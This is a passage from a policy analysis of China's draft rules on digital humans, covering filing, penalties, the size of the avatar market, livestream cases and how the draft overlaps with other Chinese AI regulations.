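Article 21 would require providers to file their algorithms with the regulator if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Technical supporters would have to file on similar terms. The CAC and the police ministry defined this category in 2018 for security assessments. It includes forums, chat groups, short videos and livestreaming, even if nobody uses them to discuss politics. It also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to do something specific.

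Huang writes that local internet offices apply the test fairly loosely, so more companies meet it. He advises retailers to consider algorithm filing even if they use an avatar only to present their own goods on their own app.

The draft refers companies to the filing procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting the service, a company submits the following through the CAC's online system:

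- its name, the form of the service and the field in which it operates,
- the type of algorithm,
- a report assessing the algorithm's risks, and
- a description for publication.

The regulator has 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number, which the company must display. The company must report changes within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 if it closes the service. In the capsule case, the software firm and the company that supplies its speech synthesis would both file. Huang adds that a supplier offering generative AI to the public may also have to file or register its model under separate rules.

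The CAC learns from a filing which company to contact and roughly how its system works. The filing does not cover what each customer does with the system, so it would not have revealed the fake medicine. A filing number is not a licence or a sign that the service is safe.

According to Digital Watch, the draft would require the same opinion-shaping services to undergo a security assessment under existing national rules. The 2018 rules let a company assess itself or hire an outside assessor. The assessment covers precautions such as identity checks, logs, complaint handling and the blocking of illegal content. The company must complete it and send the report to the local internet office and police before launching such a service, and again if the spread of illegal content shows that its precautions are inadequate. A widely shared capsule stream could therefore trigger a new assessment.

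Much of this already applies to AI avatars. Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that the Deep Synthesis Provisions require both providers and technical supporters of opinion-shaping services to file. The draft's extension to figures made without AI may add little to these filing duties. The 2022 rules cover algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, search or filter content, or make scheduling decisions. A simple motion-capture program that moves a hand-built figure does none of these, so its maker might have nothing to file.

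### Inspections

Articles 15, 17 and 23, as Huang cites them, would require companies to keep logs and give inspectors "necessary assistance". In the capsule case, the CAC might ask for the seller's identity, the stream's logs and a demonstration of the monitoring system.

The software firm also holds the faces, voices and scripts of thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong. The word "necessary" should limit inspectors to the records they have a reason to examine. The 2022 algorithm rules already require inspectors to keep personal information and trade secrets confidential, and the final measures could repeat this requirement.

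### What a violation would cost

Ma describes three levels of penalty in Article 24:

| Situation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct it by a deadline |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | Suspension of services and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Danger to life or health, with harmful consequences | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

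The highest fine requires both danger and harmful consequences. If the CAC stopped the stream before anyone took a capsule, there would be danger but no harmful consequences, so the fine could not exceed 100,000 yuan. It could reach 200,000 yuan if a viewer stopped taking insulin and ended up in hospital.

The seller faces much heavier penalties under the Drug Administration Law than under Article 24. The law sets fines of 15 to 30 times the value of the fake medicine, and treats any value below 100,000 yuan as 100,000. The minimum fine is therefore 1.5 million yuan, and the seller could also go to prison. Article 24 matters more to a provider that ignored the stream.

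The fine would be a much heavier burden for a small business than for a large one. Alibaba, which owns Tmall, had revenue of about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025, or 200,000 yuan roughly every six seconds. A one-person shop with annual sales of 300,000 yuan and a profit of 60,000 would need 20 months' profit to pay a fine of 100,000.

Many businesses in the industry are probably closer in size to the shop than to Alibaba. Huanqiu's *工信部拟制定标准规范数字人身份标识* (2026) reports that China has more than 1.14 million companies connected with digital humans, and cites a forecast of just over 40 billion yuan for the industry's size in 2025. That averages about 35,000 yuan per company. The average is crude because many of these companies may do little or no work with digital humans, but it suggests that fines too small to matter to Alibaba could put some of its smaller competitors out of business.

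Suspension is a stronger threat than a fine to most providers, because the lost revenue grows with the size of the business. A software firm with annual revenue of 12 million yuan would lose about a million yuan if the CAC suspended its service for a month, about ten times the maximum fine for a serious case.

Large companies also face much higher fines under statutes:

| Law | Relevant violation | Highest fine for a company |
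|---|---|---|
| Article 24 of the draft | Breach of the measures | 200,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law | Failure to protect data | 2 million yuan, or 10 million for the state's "core data" |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Failure to remove illegal content | 10 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Unlawful use of personal data | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

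Han Kun notes the last of these limits in a 2022 commentary. For Alibaba, 5% of turnover would be about 50 billion yuan. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for violating all three statutes.

When one act breaks several rules that carry fines, China's Administrative Penalty Law requires the authorities to apply the rule with the highest fine. If the software firm knew about the capsule stream and left it running, the CAC could use the Cybersecurity Law instead of Article 24. Article 24's low cap is therefore a loophole mainly for conduct that no statute covers. For example, omitting the "digital human" label from a figure made without AI might lead to nothing worse than an Article 24 fine.

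### Should the duties depend on size?

Ma criticises the draft's "one-size-fits-all" approach. He argues that large platforms already have review systems, while the same standards could hold back small and medium-sized ones. He would set duties by size, number of users and risk, as the EU does for platforms, and have the authorities review how well the measures work.

Article 15 allows for the scale of a business, but this only partly addresses the criticism. If software flags 1% of streams, a provider with 50,000 streams a day has 500 to check and might need five reviewers, while one with 200 streams a day has two to check. But both need monitoring software, logs, an emergency plan and a complaints system. If these cost each provider 300,000 yuan a year, the large one pays 6 yuan per daily stream and the small one pays 1,500.

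The argument for uniform duties is that harm depends more on the audience than on the size of the company. A one-person shop's avatar can reach a million people if Tmall recommends it. If small providers were exempt, sellers of fake medicine could use them to avoid the rules. A small provider's avatar can also be as dangerous as a large one's. Du Cuilan, the official at the national emergency response centre, warned in the Guangming Daily report that virtual doctors and stock advisers could endanger people's lives and property.

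These arguments justify a common minimum, but they don't require every provider to run the same system. Other Chinese rules already vary with an organisation's size. Under a text from the same weeks, organisations that handle the data of fewer than 100,000 people may inform them by public notice (Mok, *Legislation Roundup*, 2026). The Human-like Interaction Measures tie security assessments partly to user numbers (Southern Metropolis Daily, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！*, 2026).

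The CAC could require every provider to keep logs, answer complaints and be able to stop an avatar immediately. It could require continuous monitoring only from providers that have many active avatars or accept customers in medicine or finance. A small firm could avoid the expense by turning away such customers, and the capsule seller would find fewer providers willing to run its avatar without continuous monitoring.

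### Emergency suspension and the right to reply

Ma's other main objection is that immediate suspension may conflict with the Civil Code's procedure for online infringement. Under the code, a person whose rights are at stake sends the platform a notice with preliminary evidence. The platform forwards it to the accused user and takes necessary measures, such as blocking a link. The user can reply with evidence of their own. If the complainant then does not sue or go to the authorities within a reasonable time, the platform must lift the measures. Anyone whose mistaken notice causes damage is liable for that damage.

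The two procedures don't conflict over the capsule, because the Civil Code's procedure protects private rights, such as an actor's right to their image. It doesn't require a provider to keep a dangerous product on sale while waiting for the seller's reply. Even for private rights, a provider that knows about an infringement and does nothing shares liability under the code.

The objection is much more convincing when a competitor complains. Just before a big shopping festival, a rival could claim that a brand's avatar copies the face of the rival's model. Under the code, the brand could produce its licence and ask for the avatar to be restored. But if the provider feared a penalty and treated the complaint as a significant risk, it might deregister the avatar immediately, and the festival would be over by the time the brand proved its case. Published accounts mention no right to restoration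 and no compensation for a mistaken suspension.

The final measures could limit emergency action to threats such as danger to life, fraud in progress or a serious data leak, and leave disputes over likeness to the Civil Code. Even in an emergency, the provider could suspend the avatar first, then give the user a few days to reply before deregistering it. The capsule seller would gain nothing from the delay, because the avatar would already be suspended.

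## What the rules would mean for the digital human industry

The draft's monitoring duties would apply to an industry whose main selling point is low prices. For *AI网红翻车，到底谁在说"亲测有效"* (2026), the Tide News reporter 程雄 (Cheng Xiong) made a 15-second video in which an avatar reviewed a restaurant it had never visited. The video took about 12 minutes to make from three or four photographs and a script. Such clips cost as little as 10 yuan, while agencies quoted around 1,500 yuan to send a real person. A year's use of an avatar tool cost about 250 yuan.

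An advert with a famous virtual character costs far more. In *虚拟人"代言"美瞳，AI营销岂能以假乱真* (2026), the Yicai editor 顾文剑 (Gu Wenjian) reports that the listed price for an advert with Fang Taozi, the heroine of an AI-made short drama, started at 168,000 yuan for up to 60 seconds, more than many human influencers with a million followers charge.

### The size of the market

Estimates of the market differ widely because research firms count different things. *China Draft Strengthens Personal Likeness Rights*, a blog post by the training company AI CERTs, cites a figure of 33.92 billion yuan from the Chinese firm iiMedia. An earlier iiMedia forecast for 2025 put the core business of making and running digital humans at 48 billion yuan and the surrounding business they stimulate at 640 billion. The research firm IDC, which counted only AI digital humans, forecast about 10 billion yuan for 2026.

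None of these figures is official. The narrower ones are a better guide to who could afford to meet new obligations, because a software firm whose avatar sells a 100-yuan face cream earns only a small part of the 100 yuan. The count of 1.14 million companies connected with digital humans is also broad.

Large shopping platforms are among the main suppliers of digital humans. Yicai reported that more than 70,000 merchants were using JD.com's avatars by March 2026. Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime and the Nanjing company Silicon Intelligence also supply them. CIW's *China’s livestream boom just went fully digital* reports that Baidu's avatar hosts cut running costs by over 80% and raised average sales by 62%. Baidu has an interest in those numbers looking good, and avatars may sell more simply because they are on air for longer.

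Digital humans are also used outside shopping. Xinhua has had computer-generated newsreaders since 2018, and banks use avatars to answer customers. *April 2026 News* (Endicott, 2026) describes a festival in Nanning where a digital version of Liu Sanjie, a singer from local legend, greeted visitors and another digital human answered their legal questions.

### The Luo Yonghao livestream

The best-known avatar sale took place on 15 June 2025. Luo Yonghao, a technology entrepreneur who had turned to livestream selling to pay his debts, let a digital copy of himself host a sale on Baidu's shopping platform alongside a copy of his co-host, Zhu Xiaomu. According to TechNode's *Luo Yonghao’s digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025), the stream lasted more than six hours, drew over 13 million views and sold goods worth over 55 million yuan.

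Baidu's software wrote 97,000 characters of product descriptions and directed more than 8,300 movements. Over six hours, the text averaged about 270 characters a minute, roughly the pace of ordinary Mandarin speech, so the pair hardly paused. Baidu also gave a figure of 13,000, which TechNode describes as the number of items in the software's knowledge base, but 格隆匯's *百度盤前漲超1% 羅永浩數字人百度電商首播成績亮眼* reports as the number of times the software consulted it. Investors seemed mildly pleased, as Baidu's shares rose just over 1% before the market opened the next day.

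Luo's avatars sold less per hour than he did in person, which weakens the conclusion of CNBC's *AI avatars in China just proved they are ace influencers* that avatars can now outsell real people. When Luo appeared on the same platform on 23 May, he sold over 50 million yuan of goods in four hours, according to GMT8 Press (2025). That is about 12.5 million yuan an hour, against at most about 9 million for the avatars. The avatars' advantage was that they could stream for longer. They also had a famous face to copy, which an ordinary shop does not. The two Baidu sales made up only about 5% of the 2.1 billion yuan that Webull reports for his company's whole summer shopping season.

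If the draft had been in force, it would have applied at every step:

| Step | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Copying Luo and Zhu | Separate consent from each man for the use of his face and voice data |
| Agreeing the terms | A contract between Baidu and Luo's company dividing their duties on content and data |
| Preparing the product information | Data from lawful sources |
| Launching the service | An algorithm filing and a security assessment |
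| Broadcasting | A constant "digital human" sign by the figures, with software and people checking for risks |
| Handling the aftermath | Stored logs, a channel for complaints, and deletion of the data if either man withdrew consent |

Baidu would have been both the service provider and the platform, so it could have done most of this without requesting records from anyone else. Someone reading 450 characters a minute could have checked all 97,000 characters in under four hours. The live replies to viewers would have been harder to check, because nobody could read them far in advance.

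秦耳 (Qin Er, 2025) reported in *"数字人"来了,主播们将何去何从?* that Luo was startled by how good his avatar was. Other sales teams began to consider avatars because companies can't control a human host's moods and scandals.

### State support

The government has promoted digital humans for years, and Biometric Update notes that the draft encourages their use "in every field". Chen traces this support through the national plan for the digital economy, the industry ministry's plan for the metaverse, and local policies in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

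Beijing's city government set the most specific targets. Its action plan, *北京市促进数字人产业创新发展行动计划（2022-2025 年）*, called for a local industry worth more than 50 billion yuan by 2025. The other targets were one or two companies with revenue above 5 billion yuan, ten with more than 1 billion, 20 model projects and at least two industrial parks. The city offered subsidies for trying out new products, rewards for writing technical standards, and help with finance and recruitment. It also planned faster approval for concerts and variety shows with digital performers.

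Beijing probably missed its main target of 50 billion yuan. iiMedia forecast 48 billion for the core digital human business of the whole country in 2025, so the city could hardly have reached its target without counting some of the surrounding business.

Other measures followed the plan, possibly because of it. In June 2026 a development zone in the city issued a virtual idol named Yuri what Legal Daily calls the country's first "digital artist card". Applicants have to prove who owns the character and pass a content safety review. Beijing's market regulator has also drafted a local security standard for virtual humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*.

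Government policy has combined support for the industry with control from the start. The 2022 plan already instructed companies to protect personal data and take responsibility for content, and it committed the government to act against fraud. It also backed the use of digital humans as brand endorsers, which has since raised legal difficulties.

### Selling under existing law

On 13 November 2026 the market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district fined the company behind the virtual character Fang Taozi 68,288 yuan, perhaps the first such penalty in China. In August the character's Douyin account, which had gained over 400,000 followers in a month, had advertised coloured contact lenses. She said she had worn them all day and found them comfortable.

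耿娟 (Geng Juan, 2026) points out in *"方桃子"被罚，企业运营AI虚拟人广告的边界在哪？* that Fang Taozi, a virtual human, has no eyes. The regulator therefore treated her line in the contact lens advert as an invented product effect, which makes an advert false under the Advertising Law. The company had also skipped the official review required for medical device adverts, and contact lenses are in the highest-risk class of device. It admitted to a lack of professionalism and suspended its commercial work. The fine was about two-fifths of the listed price of one short advert.

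The case leaves open whether an avatar may recommend a medical device. The Advertising Law bans endorsers from doing so, but its definition of an endorser doesn't cover avatars. Read literally, the law might allow an approved advert in which the avatar praised the lenses without claiming to have worn them. Beijing Youth Daily's *AI虚拟人代言美瞳被罚，为行业划出合规红线* (2026) cites the ban against the advert anyway, while accepting that the definition excludes avatars. Amending the law would settle the question better than arguing about whether a character resembles a person.

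Luo, by contrast, probably counts as the endorser himself and would need to have used the products, because his avatar recommends them under his name and with his face. If the avatar says "I've used this for a month", people can at least check with Luo whether that is true.

Other claims are harder to judge. Yan Xiaoqing, who heads a digital advertising institute in Zhejiang, told Cheng Xiong that officials cannot treat an advert as illegal just because it uses AI, and that they have to decide whether the avatar stands in for a real person's experience. "This cream feels rich" is more or less an opinion, but "I wore it for a day and my skin improved" is a factual claim. 万姗姗 (Wan Shanshan, 2026) argues in *数字人无法"亲测"，"AI生成"更不可免责* that an "AI-generated" label does not excuse the second claim.

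Livestream sales have had their own national rules since early 2026. Under Article 35 of those rules, a host whose stream amounts to advertising has the duties of a publisher, an agent or an endorser under the Advertising Law, according to 今日热点网's *直播电商前运营成员* (2026). A former livestream manager told the site that in practice the authorities pursue merchants more than hosts or platforms, and that the fines are too light.

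Platforms also set their own restrictions. In May 2023 Douyin required a human performer to control any virtual figure that interacted with viewers in a livestream, which would have ruled out a show like Luo's. Baidu and JD.com have a reason to be more permissive, since they supply avatars to their merchants. An industry insider told Cheng Xiong that platforms often wait for a well-publicised penalty before they update their review software, partly because blocking phrases such as "I tested it myself" would also catch honest human reviewers.

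### AI actors and registers of characters

Fang Taozi came from a short drama, a format that people mostly watch on their phones. 国家广播电视总局's *9月1日起，《微短剧发展管理办法》正式施行* (2026), an order from China's broadcasting regulator, has governed these dramas since September. It covers any series with a continuous story and episodes under 20 minutes, whether its actors are human or digital.

The order sorts dramas by budget and subject. Expensive dramas, and those on any budget about politics, the police, religion or similar subjects, need a filing before production and a licence before release. Mid-budget dramas need official approval before release. The platform itself reviews the episodes of the cheapest dramas. AI actors reduce a drama's budget, so they will tend to move it into the class with the lightest official control. The platform's own checks therefore matter more for AI dramas than for most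 others.

One of those checks concerns who owns a character's face. In August 2026 Douyin's group began letting rights holders register the virtual characters in their dramas, 新腕儿 reported. There are three routes:

- For a character based on a real person, the applicant submits that person's ID number and photograph, and the person must know about it.
- For a character adapted from an existing work, the applicant submits the original name and pictures.
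- For an original character, proof of ownership is optional.

Registration reduces the risk that the platform will take the drama down for infringement. The third route seems the easiest to abuse because it requires the least evidence, so a producer who has blended a star's face into a character has an incentive to call it original. Douyin could compare each new face with those of well-known actors before registering it, but this would not protect people who aren't famous.

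Hongguo, the group's short-drama app, welcomes virtual actors with posters and joining ceremonies, as it does human actors. The media scholar Zhang Zizhong warned in Legal Daily against treating such registration as an identity card for AI. He proposed that each file record where the face and voice came from, how long the licence lasts, whether the character may sell goods, and who is responsible for it. Of these, knowing who is responsible would be the most useful to a shopper with a complaint.

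### Which costs would be new

The lawyer writing on Mondaq expects compliance costs to rise because of the consent, labelling, filing and review requirements. Existing rules on data, labelling and algorithms require much of that spending for AI avatars. Baidu would mainly have to adapt systems it already runs.

The draft would cost other businesses more. A motion-capture studio that uses no AI would have to label its work for the first time. Brands and agencies would have to pay for their own risk monitoring and do more paperwork. Huang advises retailers to check a supplier's telecom licence, algorithm filing, model registration and security grading, and to attach special AI clauses and the performer's authorisation to the contract. A retailer that lets customers make their own avatars might need its own telecom licence.

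The extra cost would be bearable for recorded clips. If a shop paid someone 40 yuan an hour to spend half an hour checking each clip, the price per clip would rise from 10 yuan to 30, still a fiftieth of the price of sending a human reviewer.

A livestream avatar saves money largely because it can work all night without staff. If the CAC interpreted "human review" to mean that someone must watch every stream, a shop would have to pay a person to monitor its avatar overnight. If one moderator could watch ten streams and step in when software raised an alarm, the shop would keep most of the savings. The final text should specify which of these it requires.

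### Small firms and honest firms

The low price of avatar tools supports Ma's worry about smaller platforms. A software firm charging 250 yuan per customer would need 1,200 customers to pay for a monitoring system that cost 300,000 yuan a year. JD.com, with 70,000 merchants, would pay about 4 yuan per merchant for the same system. Small suppliers would have to raise their prices, share a system or sell their businesses to larger ones. Shops that rent avatars would suffer less if large suppliers did the monitoring for them and didn't use their stronger position to charge more.

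Chen is optimistic that the rules would move the industry from "wild growth" to order while leaving room for innovation. A sound economic argument supports this view. Shoppers who cannot tell honest avatars from dishonest ones may avoid both, and honest shops then lose customers because of dishonest ones. Gu quotes a commenter who steers clear of anything an AI "fake person" sells. Cheng Xiong reports that the China Consumers Association found about 320,000 negative posts about improper marketing during the 2026 summer sales and named AI fakery as a new problem. The count covers all improper marketing, so it does not show how much of the damage avatars did.

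A "digital human" label cannot solve this problem, because honest and dishonest firms' avatars would carry the same label. Honest firms would benefit only if the authorities removed the dishonest ones, which is where enforcement is weakest. Cheng Xiong describes sellers who publish false reviews in bulk from temporary accounts, abandon the accounts after the first complaints and start again under a different identity. By the time officials trace an account, its real operator has often disappeared.

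Yicai reported that Zhong Zheng, a vice-president of the appliance maker Midea and a member of the national legislature, called in March 2026 for a compulsory register of digital humans. A register would help if officials could use it to find the operator, but operators could evade it by using someone else's identity. Compensating buyers from merchants' deposits, as the former livestream manager suggested, would work even after a seller had vanished. If each account required a refundable deposit of 1,000 yuan, someone who abandoned 50 accounts would lose 50,000 yuan, while an honest shop would eventually get its money back.

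## How the draft fits with China's other AI rules

A company that rents out AI avatars in China must already follow separate rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, labelling and research ethics, as well as general laws on data and cybersecurity. The draft would add another set of rules specific to digital humans.

### Why there is no single AI law

Chinese lawyers call this method "small, fast and flexible" legislation (小快灵). A regulator picks one kind of service, writes short rules for it and often issues them within a year. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls it a "small-incision" approach. A comprehensive AI law was another option, and MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* notes that observers once expected one in 2024.

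Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends this approach in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He argues that industries use AI so differently that a single law for all of them would end up as vague principles. Court cases and local laws can also show what works before the national legislature acts. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) similarly presents local AI laws as trials for national rules. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University adds that regulators could reuse tools they had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. That helps explain why filings, complaint channels and real-name checks recur in China's AI rules.

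Another, simpler reason is that the CAC needs only a few ministries to agree to a departmental rule, while a statute has to pass the national legislature. In May 2026 the State Council's legislative plan called for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, but the legislature's own plan left it at the research and drafting stage, with a review only if circumstances allowed. In July the state planning agency promised to speed up the law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported, and it made a similar promise in November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China still had no such law then.

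Zhi expects one eventually, once lawmakers understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. Because AI keeps changing, they could always say they need more time to understand it.

### The layers

The Civil Code and the statutes on data and cybersecurity are the foundation, and they apply to any technology. The Cybersecurity Law recently gained provisions on AI. The rules built on these laws mostly turn the laws' general duties into instructions for a particular service. Chen credits the draft with doing this for digital humans.

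| Rules | In force | What brings a service under them | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm rules | March 2022 | Using algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content | Algorithm filing; an off switch for personalised feeds |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | January 2023 | Generating or editing media with algorithms | Checks on users' identity, inputs and results |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Offering AI-generated content to the public | Lawful training data; filing or registration of the service |
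| Labelling Measures | September 2025 | Making or spreading AI-generated content | Visible and hidden labels |
| Ethics review measures | Spring 2026 | AI research and development that raises ethical risks | Ethics committees; expert review |
| Human-like Interaction Measures | July 2026 | Offering sustained emotional interaction | Duties on dependence and crises |
| Digital human draft | Not adopted | Using a figure with a human appearance | Consent to modelling; a constant label |

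The algorithm rules that created the filing system also forbid companies to use a shopper's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou. Under the supreme court's September guidelines, a business can be liable to consumers harmed by such pricing, Xinhua reports. A company whose avatar quoted loyal customers a higher price than new ones could therefore break the law even if the avatar was correctly labelled a "digital human".

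The Deep Synthesis Provisions are the draft's closest predecessor. Their definition includes virtual characters as well as face generation, face swapping and synthetic speech. Providers must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must check users' inputs and the results. They must also correct false information made with their services. Anyone who supplies a tool for generating or editing faces or voices has to assess its security or hire a specialist to do so.

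The draft differs from the Provisions on consent and fines, and for companies that make AI avatars, these changes could matter as much as the label. Under Article 14 of the Provisions, a company offering face or voice editing must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and obtain separate consent. If a shop uploads an actress's photograph without asking her, the company can answer that it displayed the prompt. Article 7 of the draft would put the duty to obtain consent on whoever does the modelling. That could well be the company, so a prompt might no longer be enough. The draft would also set its own fines, whereas the Provisions leave penalties to other laws.

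The generative AI measures deal with the model behind the avatar. Xie, Ren and Zhou advise providers to keep a register of where their training data came from and who owns the rights to it. If a model produces illegal content, its provider has to stop the output and then train the model further to prevent a repeat.

These measures also bear on whether the draft would apply to foreign companies. They expressly cover foreign providers, while the Human-like Interaction Measures don't mention them, so Latham & Watkins conclude that the Human-like Interaction Measures probably don't extend abroad. This weakens Jia and Long's broader reading of similar wording, since the CAC evidently names foreign companies when it wants to cover them. The CAC could settle the question for digital humans by adding a sentence to the final text.

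Ethics review comes earliest in a product's life, because it applies to research and development. A university or company sets up a committee that includes technical, legal and ethical experts. They examine a project's effects on human well-being, fairness and privacy, and whether people can control it, understand it and trace who is responsible. Duan and colleagues list three kinds of project that also need a review by outside experts:

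- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health,
- algorithms that can mobilise society or guide public opinion, and
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk.

The lawyers think emotional companions could fall into the first group. Small companies without a committee can turn to a local ethics service centre.

### What the Human-like Interaction Measures require

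The Measures cover only sustained emotional interaction with an AI that imitates a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, so customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are normally exempt. An AI language tutor might lose the exemption if it also gave a student regular emotional companionship.

The Measures set no numerical threshold for "sustained," which makes general chatbots hard to classify. Most people may use a chatbot for tax questions while one man tells it about his divorce every night for a month. A test based on what the company designed would leave the chatbot outside the Measures, while a test based on how he uses it would treat the company as offering him a companion, even though it hadn't planned to. The design test is easier to apply, but it rewards a company for keeping quiet about how people use its product. Dong and Wang also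 find it unclear who the regulated parties are, and want different duties for direct and indirect providers. That would help a firm that only supplies the language model for someone else's companion app.

The provider may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social life a goal of the service. It also may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. The rule on flattery is probably the hardest to enforce, because warmth and flattery are hard to tell apart in a single message. An inspector would learn more from the company's internal targets, such as whether it rewards its designers for longer conversations.

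If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must remind them, through a pop-up or similar notice, that they are interacting with an AI. Latham & Watkins list the reminder after two hours among the duties towards such users, but in City-Yuwa's translation of Article 18 it applies to anyone who uses the service continuously for two hours. The article doesn't define a break, so it is unclear whether a five-minute pause restarts the two-hour count.

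When a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly intends suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must step in with practical help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The duty on financial losses could protect someone who tells an AI companion that he is about to send his savings to a stranger.

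Contacting someone can also do harm. Suppose a woman lists her husband as her emergency contact when she signs up, and a year later tells her AI companion that she wants to die because he beats her. Read literally, Article 13 requires the provider to call him. It would be safer to let the provider contact a crisis service instead when the conversation suggests that the emergency contact may be a danger to the user.

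Users can copy and delete their chat histories, and the provider needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information in them. Some companies used to train on chats unless users opted out, and Duan and colleagues expect them to change this practice. The consent rule covers a message like "I've been diagnosed with depression" but not one like "I like football". Sorting millions of messages by sensitivity is error-prone, so a careful company would ask for consent before training on any of them or leave them all out.

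Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) ties security assessments to thresholds such as one million registered users. Another threshold is 100,000 monthly users. Article 22 also requires an assessment when a company launches a companion service or adds companion features, so a start-up with 500 users is not exempt. A major technical change or a risk to national security or the public interest also triggers an assessment. The company sends the report to the provincial internet office. It covers, among other things, how the company handles crises, what data it trains on, and how long people of different ages use the service.

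The fines for companion apps match those in the digital human draft, but app stores can impose a stronger sanction. They must check each companion app's assessment and filing, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Criminal law may also apply. Chambers reports that the founder of the AI service Alien Chat faces prosecution over pornographic content it generated.

### Behaviour and identity

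Duan and colleagues distinguish between an AI's behaviour and its identity. The Measures mainly govern behaviour, which is why they deal with topics such as flattery and suicide, while the draft mainly governs identity and so deals with topics such as stage names and the dead.

Whether a service uses someone's identity is an imperfect test of which text applies. An invented virtual singer uses nobody's identity, but she would still need the draft's label because she looks human. A chatbot that writes in the style of a living film star, under his name but without a picture, does use his identity but falls outside the draft, so the star would have to rely on the Civil Code's protection of his name and dignity. The draft would also regulate relationships by banning virtual partners for minors.

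What a product does is a more reliable guide to which rules apply. The Measures apply if an AI offers sustained emotional interaction, and the draft would apply if the service uses a virtual figure with a human appearance. A product can meet both conditions, and the lawyers themselves advise companies to start from a product's features because several sets of rules can apply to it.

### Three products

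Suppose a company offers the Chinese public a text-only companion, a photorealistic sales avatar and a companion with a film star's face. A language model generates the words for all three.

| Rules | Text-only companion | Sales avatar | Companion with a star's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and cybersecurity statutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm filing | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
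| Generative AI measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling Measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert ethics review | Possibly | Possibly, at large scale | Possibly |
| Human-like Interaction Measures | Yes | Normally no | Yes |
| Digital human draft | No | Yes | Yes |

A text-only companion falls outside the draft but still faces heavy regulation. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, though known as rules on deepfakes, apply to it because they also cover generated text and dialogue.

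The Measures don't cover the sales avatar as long as it only sells. Suppose, though, that a pensioner watches every evening, and the avatar greets her by name, asks about her knees and then recommends an expensive ointment. If that amounts to sustained emotional interaction, the Measures forbid manipulating her into an unreasonable purchase. If it doesn't, she would have to rely on consumer law and, once the draft is adopted, its ban on malicious inducement to buy. The company can tell whether the Measures apply only by looking at how the avatar interacts with its regular viewers, which a design document may not show.

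The star's companion would need consent from the star to use his face and voice, and separate consent from each user whose sensitive messages the company wants for training. If the star withdraws consent and the company has to deregister the figure, users may lose a companion they have talked to for years. The Measures require a company to warn users before it ends a service or, if it can't, to publish a notice promptly. The star's right should come first, because nobody should have to let strangers keep using his likeness as a virtual boyfriend. The company could still keep the chat histories available and explain to users what happened.

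This companion also shows where the duplication lies. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, the Measures and the draft all refer to the filing procedure in the 2022 algorithm rules, so one filing, kept up to date, may satisfy all three. The generative AI filing is separate. Security assessments overlap more. If the authorities decide that the companion can influence public opinion, the company could need one

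- for the tool that generates the face and voice,
- for a new synthetic media product,
- for a generative AI service,
- for a companion service, and
- for a digital human service.

A single report might cover several of these, but the rules don't guarantee that the authorities will accept it.

### Other drafts that affect digital humans

Beijing's police bureau has proposed a local security standard for virtual humans with far more practical detail than the national draft. Hidden marks would have to survive compression, cropping and noise, which metadata labels often do not. Operators would need a way to shut a model down at once. A virtual human's clothes would have to suit its job, and backgrounds could not contain political symbols. In government offices, a virtual human could give advice but not approve an application, and in medicine, professionals would have to check what it says.

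When a service closes, the standard would require the operator to delete the service's training data irrecoverably, record how it did so, and test that nothing remains. The standard doesn't expressly list the model's parameters among the data to delete, so it's unclear whether they must be deleted too. The draft leaves the same question open when a performer withdraws consent. The standard's definition also differs from the draft's, because it describes figures made by training models, which seems to exclude those an artist builds by hand. Under China's Standardization Law, local standards are only recommended, but an inspector could still use this one to judge whether an operator follows good practice.

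The July 2026 revision of the general internet rules would carry more legal weight because it would be a State Council regulation. Its Article 20 would forbid anyone to evade real-name checks with false or stolen identity details, or to give others technical help in doing so. This would cover much of the content of the digital human draft's provisions on identity checks, whether or not the offender used a virtual figure. Article 18 of the revision would require every internet service to have a system for guiding content, as Article 15 of the digital human draft would for digital humans. If the State Council adopts the revision first, the CAC could shorten its draft by referring to the revision.

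The CAC's draft on cyberbullying, published on 29 July, deals with what happens after someone has made an abusive avatar. *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (Stan, 2026) describes duties to detect harassment, keep blacklists of repeat offenders and offer a "one-click protection" that blocks incoming messages and comments. If pupils made a digital double of a classmate and had it confess to stealing, the digital human draft would forbid the double, and the cyberbullying draft would help her when hundreds of strangers wrote to her about it. Blocking their messages wouldn't stop them from watching the clip, so she would also need the platform to take it down.

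### Speed against overlap

Speed is the strongest argument for separate rules. The CAC finished the Human-like Interaction Measures within months, while the comprehensive AI law is still in preparation. Waiting for that law would have left companion apps without rules on crises or dependence. The separate texts are also more precise than a general law could easily be. For example, they can require a reminder every two hours for companions, where it makes sense, without imposing it on a shop's refund avatar, where it would be pointless.

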